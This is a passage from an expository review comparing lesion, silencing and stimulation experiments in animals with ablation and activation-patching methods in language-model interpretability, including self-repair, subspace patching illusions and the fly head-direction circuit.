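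The tasks may also be too crude. The arms of a T-maze point in opposite directions, so a rat whose sense of direction is wrong by 80° could still choose correctly. In the radial maze, an error above 22.5° would point the rat closer to the wrong arm, so crudeness is less likely to explain normal performance there. Tasks in which rats carry food home across an open table are more sensitive. Rats with lesions of the anterodorsal thalamus often arrive at a hole next to their own, as if their heading were slightly off. When Dillingham and Vann wrote, nobody had managed to run this test with selective mammillary lesions.

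Training before surgery can also hide a deficit. Lesions of the postsubiculum impaired homing in rats that had never done the task, but another study found no impairment in rats that had practised it before surgery.

These experiments show that rats can solve many direction tasks without the signal from the lateral mammillary nuclei, but not that healthy rats ignore it. A healthy rat might use the signal in the T-maze and switch to another method only after losing it. To test what healthy rats do, an experimenter has to disturb the signal before the rat can adapt. This is one reason the 2017 experiment with light, in which rats made homing errors within the range of their cells' drift, is more informative about use. Dillingham and Vann recommend this kind of brief, reversible inactivation.

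### When sudden silencing exaggerates

Brief inactivation can also mislead, as Otchy and colleagues showed in zebra finches in 2015. Suddenly silencing NIf, a region that sends signals to the song-control area HVC, stopped normal singing. Birds with permanent NIf lesions recovered within days, so adult birds can evidently sing without NIf.

Otchy and colleagues traced the early disruption to HVC, which had adapted to a certain level of input from NIf. Losing that input disturbed HVC's activity, and the song recovered as that activity returned to normal over the following days. The immediate effect of silencing NIf therefore came largely from disturbing HVC. They saw the same mismatch in rats, where briefly inactivating the motor cortex disrupted a learned skill that recovers after permanent lesions.

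Young birds may depend on NIf in a way that adults do not. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* notes that inactivating NIf in juveniles made their partly learned song revert to subsong, an early, babble-like stage. A region can therefore be necessary for learning a behaviour even if it is not needed to perform it later.

A behavior can recover even when the lost cells were important to it. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very similar to the originals again. But some HVC activity remained abnormal, including lower firing of single neurons while the birds were in the dark. The circuit seems to produce the same song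 in a somewhat different way than before. Healthy birds probably use those neurons, even though birds can sing without them after months of adjustment.

Sudden loss can therefore make a region look more important than it is, and long recovery can make it look less important. Neither effect seems to have distorted the fly results. The potassium channel silences EPG neurons permanently, while the synaptic blocker that Mussells Pires and colleagues used in these cells works only when the fly is warm. Flies lost the ability to hold a chosen or remembered heading with both methods. If the shock of sudden silencing were responsible, the permanently silenced flies should have recovered.

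### Removing one part, then both

When an animal behaves normally without a region, the region may be irrelevant, or another region may be able to do the same job. Removing both at once can distinguish between these possibilities. In monkeys, electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field (in the cortex) or the superior colliculus (in the midbrain) makes the eyes jump. According to *Methods matter*, destroying one of these areas impairs eye movements only temporarily, whereas destroying both impairs them permanently. Someone who had tested only single lesions could have concluded that neither area was necessary.

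Li and colleagues (2016) used the same logic to study how a mouse holds a planned movement in mind. During a delay before the mouse responds, neural activity in a premotor area on each side of the brain predicts which way it will move. Hu and colleagues describe three accounts of this activity. Each side might maintain it alone, the two sides might hold redundant copies, or each side might depend on the other.

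Li and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere. This displaced its activity, which quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement once the silencing ended. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay, so the silenced hemisphere in the first experiment must have recovered the plan from the intact one. They also cut the fibres that connect the hemispheres and found that each could still maintain the activity on its own. The experiments suggest that the hemispheres hold partly redundant copies of the plan, each of which can restore the other.

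The recovery after one-sided silencing could easily have been misread, because an attractor and a readout driven by an intact source both return to their earlier state after a small disturbance. Only silencing both hemispheres showed that the other hemisphere had been supplying the missing information.

The rat's compass has some redundancy of this kind too. Each lateral mammillary nucleus sends signals to the thalamus on both sides. After a lesion of one nucleus, heading tuning in the thalamus deteriorates but recovers within a few days, while a lesion of both abolishes it permanently. The rats that did well in the mazes had lost both nuclei, so they relied on something outside them. A combined lesion of the mammillary nuclei and the parietal cortex would test the parallel pathway that Dillingham and Vann propose. If rats with both lesions failed in the dark T-maze but rats with only one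 did not, each pathway could probably compensate for the loss of the other.

### Losing the landmark and keeping the bump

All the lesions above could affect behaviour in more than one way. A fish that fails to keep a course relative to a landmark may have lost its sense of heading, or it may have a working compass that the landmark no longer corrects. Recording the compass's activity after the lesion distinguishes these two possibilities.

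SyNergy's *Zebrafish compass neurons learn visual anchoring* (2026), a research cluster's summary of work by Tanaka and colleagues, reports such an experiment in larval fish. In a virtual environment, the fish's bump normally stays aligned with the scene and follows when the landmarks jump. The researchers used a laser to cut fibres on one side of the brain that carry visual signals from the habenula, a small structure near the top of the brain, to the region where the heading cells connect. The bump no longer stayed aligned with the landmarks, but the researchers could still detect it.

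The pathway is therefore needed to anchor the heading to the outside world, but not to produce a bump. A ring attractor model predicts this result, which is harder to explain if visual input alone creates the bump. The recorded cells could still be a readout of a ring attractor elsewhere in the brain.

### Lesions in a machine that people understand

In 2017 Jonas and Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand. They simulated the 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, and treated three video games as its behaviours. They disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

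Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games. Each transistor does a small part of a general operation, such as adding two numbers, and one game may happen to need that part at start-up when the others don't. A neuroscientist might therefore be wrong to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because disabling it stopped only Donkey Kong.

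This is a serious challenge to the reasoning about flies, which also relied on one behaviour failing while another survived. Such a selective loss is strong evidence about a component's role only when the tasks differ in the variable at issue and in little else. Jonas and Kording's three games differ in many ways, so a transistor that only one of them needs could have almost any function. Facing the wind and returning to a remembered wind direction involve the same fly, ball and turning movements. They differ mainly in whether the fly needs an internal heading, and a theory of EPG neurons had predicted which task would fail.

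### Removing parts of a language model

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation, a form of activation patching, with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.

Suppose an attention head adds either 6 or 4 to the score of the word "are", depending on whether the subject of the sentence is plural or singular, and each case is equally common. On a sentence with a plural subject:

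- Zero ablation lowers the score by 6.
- Mean ablation replaces 6 with 5, so it lowers the score by 1.
- Resample ablation leaves the score unchanged half the time and lowers it by 2 the other half, for an average of 1.

Only 1 of those 6 points reflects what the head detected about the subject. The other 5 are a constant that the head adds to every sentence, and later layers may rely on it. Zero ablation removes the constant as well, much as silencing NIf removed HVC's usual level of input along with any information it carried. Resample ablation keeps the constant but can insert wrong information, so any harm may come from that and not only from losing the right information. In 2024 Li and Janson proposed searching for the constant replacement that harms the model least, which makes any remaining harm harder to attribute to a badly chosen value.

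The test inputs matter as much as the replacement. If removing a component raises the model's error by 2 units on one word in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, the average error rises by 0.002 units. The component will look useless when tested on ordinary text, just as the damage to PFL3 cells could have gone unnoticed in flies that chose their own course. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions that hold the character count, and avoided this problem by looking separately at places where the next token was a line break.

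### Removing a variable instead of a component

A variable may be spread over many components, so deleting any one of them could leave it intact. Elazar and colleagues (2021) developed a method called amnesic probing, which removes a variable from the activations at a chosen layer:

1. Train a linear probe to read the variable, such as each word's part of speech.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses.
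3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations, and measure how much worse it predicts words.

The control for deleting a property from BERT was to delete the same number of random directions, since any large deletion might do damage. How accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much deleting it reduced BERT's performance. This is direct evidence that a probe's score is a poor measure of how much a model uses a property.

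The method can underestimate or overestimate how much the model relies on the variable. It removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers might recover the variable from some nonlinear combination of the remaining activations. The deleted directions may also carry other information, so removing them could make the model worse for reasons unrelated to the variable. Lesions cause a similar problem when they spread into neighbouring tissue, which Dillingham and Vann describe as a constant difficulty with the small nuclei of the head-direction system.

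### Self-repair

Models can also compensate for ablated components. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they ablated the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in a model recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

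Later heads read the residual stream, and what they write depends on its contents. A later head may add little if an earlier head has already written the answer, but it can add more if the answer is missing. This change involves no new learning, because the network's weights stay the same.

An invented example shows how far this can distort a measurement. Suppose the correct word normally scores 10.0. Head A contributes 2.0, a group of later backup heads contributes 0.5, and everything else contributes 7.5. When an experimenter removes head A, the backup heads increase their contribution by 1.4.

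| What the experimenter does | Head A | Backup heads | Everything else | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Removes head A | 0 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Removes the backup heads | 2.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Removes both | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Removes head A and freezes the backup heads at their normal output | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

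Head A normally contributes 2.0 to the score, four times as much as the backup heads, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6. Single ablations therefore make head A look about as important as the backup heads.

The joint ablation shows the redundancy. The two separate drops add up to 1.1, but removing both together causes a drop of 2.5. The difference of 1.4 is exactly the amount that the backup heads had restored. Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the two hemispheres.

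Both 0.6 and 2.0 are correct, but they measure different things. Removing head A would lower the model's output by 0.6, which matters to someone who wants to delete the head to save computation. The 2.0 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know where the answer comes from in a normal run.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text, whereas earlier studies had mostly used narrow tasks. When they ablated single attention heads, they found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. A correction factor that turns 0.6 back into 2.0 on one prompt could therefore give the wrong value on another.

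Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before a model turns the residual stream into scores, it rescales the stream to a standard length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything left in it, including other contributions to the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this can restore up to about 30% of a head's direct contribution. They also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. Removing the head also stops this cancelling, so the score falls less than expected.

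### Experiments that a brain does not allow

In an animal, compensation takes time, so researchers can try to measure a lesion's effect before compensation begins. A model's later layers respond within the same run, which leaves no such interval. Researchers can instead prevent the response by freezing the later heads, which means saving their outputs from a normal run and forcing the model to reuse them, as in the last row of the table. To separate NIf's own contribution from the disturbance in HVC in a similar way, Otchy and colleagues would have had to silence NIf while holding every neuron in HVC to its normal activity, which no current technique can do. Freezing also has a drawback, since it puts the model in a combination of states that might never occur in normal use.

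A model can also be run on exactly the same input with and without the ablation, so if the computation is deterministic, any difference in the output comes from the ablation. Mussells Pires and colleagues had to compare groups of flies that differed in many other ways, and one of their two runs gave only borderline evidence.

Joint ablations are far easier in language models than in animals, where each additional lesion means another group of subjects and more damage to nearby tissue. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and a researcher could test all of them on a set of prompts. Testing every larger group soon becomes impractical, because there are hundreds of trillions of ways to choose ten heads from 144. If any one of ten heads can replace the others, an experimenter who tests only pairs may find no effect. Finding no effect is therefore weak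 evidence that the model doesn't use a variable, unless the experimenter has also looked for what might be replacing it.

Researchers can imitate the finches' long recovery by training a model further after an ablation. If performance returns, the network can learn the task without that component, but the original network may still have relied on it. Performance early in retraining may be more informative than the final score, as it was for the rats in the rectangular pool, which had a striking deficit at first but eventually performed normally.

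## Interventions that create the effect they report

Ablation can miss a representation that a system uses, because other components may compensate for its loss. Stimulation and patching can lead to the opposite mistake, because they may push the system into a state it never reaches by itself and change its behaviour through a pathway it doesn't normally use. The experimenter then mistakes an effect created by the intervention for evidence that the system normally uses the representation.

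Suppose someone used light to excite all the EPG neurons in the fly's compass equally. The compass normally has one bump of activity, so no heading corresponds to this state. If the fly then stopped or spun around, we would learn that EPG neurons can influence movement, but very little about how the fly uses its heading.

### On and off the manifold

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, describe this problem geometrically. The activity of a group of neurons is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and during a task the point stays within a small part of that space, called the manifold. An on-manifold intervention, such as rotating the compass bump by 60°, moves the activity to another point on the manifold. An off-manifold intervention, such as activating the whole ring, moves it to a point that the activity never reaches naturally.

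If an on-manifold intervention changes behaviour as predicted, the neurons probably carry whatever drives the behaviour, although a smaller group might be enough. A null result is also informative, because the neurons were in a state that normally accompanies different behaviour. Jazayeri and Afraz consider a null result from an off-manifold intervention among the least informative. The region may be irrelevant, or the stimulation may have missed the pattern that matters.

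Off-manifold interventions can also produce strange effects. Researchers stimulated the human retina at close to the width of a single cone, which is finer than anything the eye normally encounters. People saw a wide range of colours, including some they had never experienced. Jazayeri and Afraz suggest that if research had started with this method, scientists might have missed the basic principle that colour vision depends on three types of cone.

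No intervention on part of a brain is completely natural. If an experimenter moves the bump in the EPG neurons, other neurons may briefly keep the old heading, leaving the brain in a combination of states that never normally occurs. Jazayeri and Afraz accept this because an experimenter has to separate a variable from its usual causes to test its effects. "On-manifold" therefore only has meaning for a stated group of neurons. Similarly, a patched layer in a language model can have a natural activation that doesn't fit the rest of the prompt.

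Current tools often produce neural activity that is off the manifold. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* describes stimulating about a cubic millimetre of a visual area and producing pictures of the resulting changes in perception. A scoring algorithm rated only 3 of 20 pictures as natural. This evidence is indirect because the algorithm scored the pictures, not the neural activity.

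### A large push that changed nothing

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation* (2022), O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues used light to excite neurons in the motor cortex of two monkeys as they reached for targets. Each 200-millisecond pulse moved the population's activity further than the distance between any two states it visited in the normal task. The reaches did not change, although the monkeys started slightly later if the pulse hit a premotor area at the go signal. Once the light was off, the activity quickly returned to its usual course.

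The motor cortex does have a role in reaching, since some reaches changed when O'Shea and colleagues stimulated it electrically instead. They found that stimulation affected a reach only to the extent that it altered activity within a small set of dimensions, which they identified as governing the task's dynamics, so the direction of the change in activity matters more than its size.

Those dimensions were not simply the ones in which activity varied most. The light also pushed activity along the high-variance dimensions, further than a randomly oriented push would have. A model fitted only to normal activity predicted that this disturbance would fade slowly, but it faded fast. Interpretability researchers often restrict an intervention to the main directions of natural variation, and this result is a reason to doubt that such interventions always affect the computation.

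An intervention can also put activity into a natural state by an unnatural route. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests distinguishing "on-dynamics" from "off-dynamics" perturbations, since activity normally moves along its manifold in particular ways. For example, if a bump jumps straight to the opposite side of the compass, its new position is ordinary, but a fly turning smoothly would never move it there in one step.

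### What the compass controls rule out

Testing flies that lack the light-sensitive protein can rule out effects of the laser's heat or light. It doesn't test for effects of off-manifold activity, because these flies' neurons never enter the unnatural state. Stimulating a similar cell type is a better check for that. In a comparison of PFL3 and PFL1 neurons, for example, only PFL3 stimulation made flies turn.

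Kim and colleagues had another safeguard. Their artificial bump settled to about natural brightness once the laser stopped, and they took the important measurements after that, when the compass was in a state it could have reached by itself.

Language models have no such waiting period. The next layer processes a patched activation immediately, even if it is unnatural, so the experimenter has to check directly whether it is natural.

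### The subspace patching illusion

To patch one variable and leave the rest of a component's activation alone, researchers often replace only the activation's value along a chosen direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this kind of patch can produce exactly the predicted output by activating a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose a component's activation is two numbers, (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B, and the rest of the network uses only the second number. Changing that number could change the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. So although the first number distinguishes A from B, the component does not help the network distinguish them in normal operation.

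Now patch A with B's value along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. A's value along *v* is 1/√2 and B's is −1/√2, so the patch has to move A by −√2 along the diagonal:

(1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The rest of the network now receives −1 instead of 0. The first number differs between the inputs, and the diagonal transfers that difference to the second number.

| What the experimenter replaces in A | New activation | What the network reads |
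|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The value along the diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 |

Replacing the whole activation has no effect, while replacing part of it does. This would be odd if the component normally supplied the variable.

Makelov and colleagues also built a network in which patching gives a false result that looks perfect. The network copies its input *x* to its output, using three hidden units with activations *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, but the second unit is normally 0, so only the third affects the output. If an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5 along the diagonal of the first two units, the hidden activations become 3, 2 and 1. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been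 5.

An automatic search might find such a direction, though nobody would choose it by hand. Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, uses training to find the direction whose replacement best produces the predicted answers. Nothing in the training favors directions that the network normally uses. The search could find many directions that the network doesn't normally use in feed-forward blocks, because these blocks compute a long list of numbers and then compress it. In GPT-2 small, the list has 3,072 numbers and the output has 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can vary without affecting the output.

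Makelov and colleagues ran the search on GPT-2, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as earlier studies, in which the correct completion is the name that appears only once. They looked for a direction that represents which name came first. They searched in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and separately in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the average preference is zero, and a negative figure means the preference grew.

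| What they replaced | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the feed-forward block, the disconnected part is everything that cannot affect the block's output. For the residual stream, it is everything that cannot directly affect where the main name-copying heads attend. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the block but little in the stream. Overfitting does not explain the result in the block, because the researchers tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. They also replaced the block's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, although random weights contain nothing learned about the order of names.

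### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects a direction that everyone accepts as genuine. In the copying network, the third unit carries the signal. But raising that unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction counts as disconnected. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is only a fifth of the original effect. A large drop therefore doesn't prove that a direction is spurious.

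Wu and colleagues also doubt that the search found anything in GPT-2's feed-forward block. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failed search. The percentage in the table can mislead when a model is unsure. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference has halved but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of this size could reliably change the answer.

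The two groups also disagree about how to describe the geometry. One possible description is that the two-number component has two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which both carry the difference between A and B and both affect the output, but their effects cancel exactly. On this description, the patch only separates the two diagonals. Wu and colleagues regard such facts as discoveries about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues accept that the description is possible but think it unlikely, because their argument implies that almost every feed-forward block between two communicating components would contain such a pair, whatever its weights.

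More patching can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same output after every patch. But on either description, the block as a whole does not provide GPT-2 with information about which name came first. The patch is evidence that changing the direction can change the model's output, but poor evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

Even the comparison with a whole component depends on how the researcher sets the component's boundaries. If a researcher treated all three units of the copying network as one component, replacing it would change the output to 5, and the misleading diagonal would pass. Makelov and colleagues defend the usual boundaries by arguing that attention heads and feed-forward blocks tend to do different jobs. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because anything passed forward at that position has to go through it.

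### How far interventions move activations

The misleading patch works by changing a number that never varies naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured whether common methods also produce unnatural activations. They tested a version of distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders (which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features), and a method that adds the average difference between two groups of activations. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

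It is hard to swap coordinates between natural states without producing an unnatural one. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

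An intervention can push a value outside its natural range without doing harm. If later layers respond only to whether the value is positive, changing it from 2 to 50 doesn't affect them. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being tested. A change whose effects cancel out by the final layer doesn't undermine a claim about the output, but it could still invalidate one about the layers in between.

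A small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B illustrates the harmful case. It has three hidden units and answers A if any of them is active. One of the two natural A inputs activates the first unit, the other activates the second, and the two natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes turns both B inputs into A, as intended. For one B input, the change runs through the first unit, as it might in normal operation. For the other, it runs entirely through the third unit, which is silent for all four natural inputs. Scoring only the network's answers would count both changes as successes and miss this difference.

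In an extended version of the network, the activity in the third unit also lets a context signal that would normally be too weak to matter produce a third class, C. A patch can therefore work on every test prompt and still produce the wrong output on others.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In artificial tasks, alignments with less divergence also transferred better to new classes (R² = 0.73). That is reasonable evidence that divergence matters in small networks. For language models, the study shows that divergence is common, but not that it has led researchers to false conclusions. Grant and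 colleagues have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, and they note that hidden pathways could still be active after divergence is reduced.

### When the map does the computing

Distributed alignment search normally applies a linear map, a rotation of the activation space's axes, before choosing which axes to patch. Nonlinear maps, which can also bend the space, could find variables that a network might store in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that each layer's activation still identifies the input, that every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output, and that the network solves the task.

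An extremely complicated map can recover the input from the activation, compute what the hypothesised algorithm would answer after a swap, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network's output then matches the algorithm's perfectly, but only because the map computed the answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the same kind of sentence about two names. With non-linear maps, even models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, although they could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned. But those scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

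The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. The learned maps failed on test sentences with names that were absent from training. This makes the problem less serious in practice, but the dilemma remains. Limiting the map too strictly may exclude the form in which a network stores a variable, and limiting it too loosely may allow the map to create the variable itself. Circular variables are less of a problem, because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle and swap the whole plane.

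Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that an experiment can only narrow the possibilities to a set of hypotheses that all predict the same result, and that researchers should state that set. In their analogy, looking at or weighing two iron filings can't reveal that one is magnetised, but bringing a magnet close can. For a match found with a non-linear map, the set includes the possibility that the map itself created the match, and testing the map on new names is one way to check this.

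### Checks on an intervention

Researchers can compare patched activations with natural ones, both at the patched layer and in the units that receive input from it. In the two-number example, patching changes the second number to −1, although it is always 0 naturally. In Grant and colleagues' network, the warning sign is activity in a unit that is silent for every natural input. This check is harder in a large model because a few hundred prompts can't map the natural range in thousands of dimensions. Following the curve of natural activations helps, as it did when researchers steered a model from Monday to Thursday, but the motor cortex results show that natural-looking directions may still fail to capture the computation.

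Random directions are a common control for general damage, but they are unlikely to open a dormant pathway, because two random directions in GPT-2's residual stream are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. A trained search can easily find such a pathway, so a better control is to repeat the entire search on a network with random weights. Makelov and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues both got successful patches that way, so success in a trained network isn't by itself evidence of anything the network learned.

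Testing on held-out inputs detects maps that have memorised their training examples, provided the test set excludes anything they could have memorised. For the sentence task, the test set needs new names as well as new sentences. The misleading direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block still passed this test. Limiting the map's complexity would not have exposed it either, because a single straight direction is about as simple as a map can be. Such limits help rule out maps that perform the task themselves. It also helps to report how the score changes as the map becomes more complex.

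The most useful check is to work out what a rival hypothesis predicts before running the experiment. If GPT-2's feed-forward block normally supplies the order of the names, replacing its whole activation should weaken the model's preference for the correct name. If the narrower patch merely opened a dormant pathway, replacing the whole activation should have little effect. In the fly experiment that moved the goal signal, the rival hypothesis was that stimulation disturbed the animal in some general way. Such a disturbance might well have changed the fly's course, but it would not explain why the two headings were 166° apart, close to the 173° predicted from the positions of the laser spots.

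## Wiring diagrams and weights: tracing what reads the representation

An intervention can change behaviour through a pathway that the system doesn't normally use. A wiring diagram helps researchers judge such results because it shows which pathways exist. If no chain of connections leads from neuron A to neuron B, B can't read A's activity, however closely the two correlate. If A contacts B, B is a candidate reader that an experimenter can record or silence next.

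*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) provides the most complete diagram of the fly's compass. It uses electron microscopy to map the roughly 3,000 neurons of the central complex and the synapses between them. An earlier study, *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman, 2018), tested 70 pairs of cell types by stimulating one with light and checking whether the other responded. It found many inputs to the region but few outputs. The 2021 map revealed several new output pathways, and so added candidate readers of the representation.

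A missing synapse in the wiring diagram is weaker evidence than a synapse that is present, because one cell could still influence another in ways the microscope images did not show. These include gap junctions, which join cells electrically, and signalling by neuropeptides, which is common in the central complex.

### How P-EN neurons move the bump

In the ring model, a second set of connections moves the bump around the ring when the animal turns. A 2017 study by Jonathan Green and colleagues identified P-EN neurons as the cells that do this in the fly, and *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reported the same finding that year.

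P-EN neurons pick up an EPG neuron's signal in the protocerebral bridge and send it back to a neighbouring sector of the ellipsoid body. Those from the left half of the bridge connect slightly clockwise of where the signal started, and those from the right half slightly anticlockwise. When the fly turns left, the left P-EN neurons fire more strongly. They excite EPG neurons just clockwise of the bump, so the bump moves clockwise.

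Electrical recordings from 12 P-EN neurons fit this account. Cells on each side fired more during turns toward that side. Their spikes came an average of 123 milliseconds after the peak of the turn, so the cells seem to respond to turns rather than command them. To test whether P-EN neurons push the EPG bump, Green and colleagues stimulated them, and the bump jumped to a new position.

P-EN neurons also help sustain the bump. When researchers blocked their output, the bump became weaker and more variable, although the flies walked as much as control flies. But the loop seemed to involve more cell types than P-EN and EPG neurons. In dissected brains, activating P-EN neurons reliably excited EPG neurons, but activating EPG neurons with weak light sometimes excited P-EN neurons, sometimes inhibited them and sometimes had no effect.

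### What electron microscopy confirmed

These studies inferred most connections from the overlap of cells' branches under a light microscope. In *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020) used electron microscopy to look for the synapses themselves. They also measured each cell type's gene expression to work out which transmitter it releases, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits its targets. They then blocked the output of several cell types and watched the EPG bump. The table compares what the ring model needs with what they found. The result of blocking P-EN neurons comes from the 2017 work.

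| What the model needs | Connections found | What happened after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Active compass cells sustain the bump | EPG neurons contact one another and excite other cells that feed back to them | With EPG output blocked, the EPG bump was lost |
| Active compass cells suppress distant ones | Δ7 neurons collect input from EPG neurons across the bridge and contact EPG neurons elsewhere in it | With Δ7 output blocked, the bump survived but moved erratically |
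| Turning signals shift the bump | P-EN neurons contact EPG neurons in a neighbouring sector | With P-EN output blocked, the bump weakened |
| Landmarks correct the bump | Visual ring neurons contact EPG neurons | With their visual input blocked, errors were as large as in darkness |

The EPG result addresses the possibility that a hidden second ring might have sustained Kim and colleagues' artificial bumps. If that ring could sustain a bump by itself, the EPG neurons should have kept their bump after losing their output. Instead, activity rose across the whole ellipsoid body whenever the fly turned. The EPG neurons are therefore a necessary part of the loop that maintains the heading.

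Blocking the Δ7 neurons did not widen the EPG bump or produce a second one, so some other source of inhibition must help to shape it. This was less expected, because theorists had proposed that the Δ7 neurons supply the inhibition that keeps the bump single. These neurons also have a bump of their own directly opposite the EPG bump, as that role requires.

P-EG neurons contact PEN2 neurons, a subtype of P-EN, which then contact the EPG neurons. This was also a surprise, because P-EG neurons had looked well placed to excite EPG neurons directly. When Turner-Evans and colleagues silenced PEN2 neurons, the bump almost disappeared in darkness but remained when the fly could see a stripe. Someone who tested only flies with a landmark could have concluded that PEN2 neurons don't matter for holding the heading.

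### From the compass to the legs

PFL3 neurons get about 80% of their heading signal from Δ7 neurons and the rest directly from EPG neurons. The Δ7 neurons are mostly inhibitory, so each PFL3 neuron should receive the least inhibition when the fly faces that neuron's preferred direction. Westeinde and colleagues recorded from individual cells while making the scene jump around the fly. Inhibitory inputs became more frequent when the jump moved the heading away from the cell's preferred direction, and less frequent when it moved the heading closer.

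The Δ7 neurons also reshape the bump into a cosine wave, which makes it easy to compare two directions. A cosine wave of activity across a population can represent an arrow, with the peak's position giving the arrow's direction and its height giving the length. Adding two waves cell by cell then adds the arrows they represent.

Suppose a group of cells receives one wave centred on a copy of the heading, h, and another centred on the goal, g. If each cell only added its inputs, the group's total would be the same for every heading, because a cosine averages to zero around the circle. The cells therefore need a nonlinear response. Squaring is the simplest one to work out by hand. For a cell with preferred direction φ, it gives

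average over the group of [cos(φ − h) + cos(φ − g)]² = 1 + cos(h − g)

This is 2 when the copy of the heading lines up with the goal, and 0 when the two point in opposite directions.

In the model of Westeinde and colleagues, the right and left PFL3 groups receive copies of the heading shifted by 67.5° in opposite directions. Let e be the fly's error, positive when it faces to the right of its goal. With squaring, the activity of the two groups is

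right group = 1 + cos(e + 67.5°)

left group = 1 + cos(e − 67.5°)

right minus left = −2 sin(67.5°) sin(e), or about −1.85 sin(e)

A positive difference turns the fly right. The table also includes PFL2 neurons, whose copy of the heading is shifted by 180°.

| Where the fly faces | Right PFL3 | Left PFL3 | Right minus left | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° left of it | 1.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
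| 90° left of it | 1.92 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
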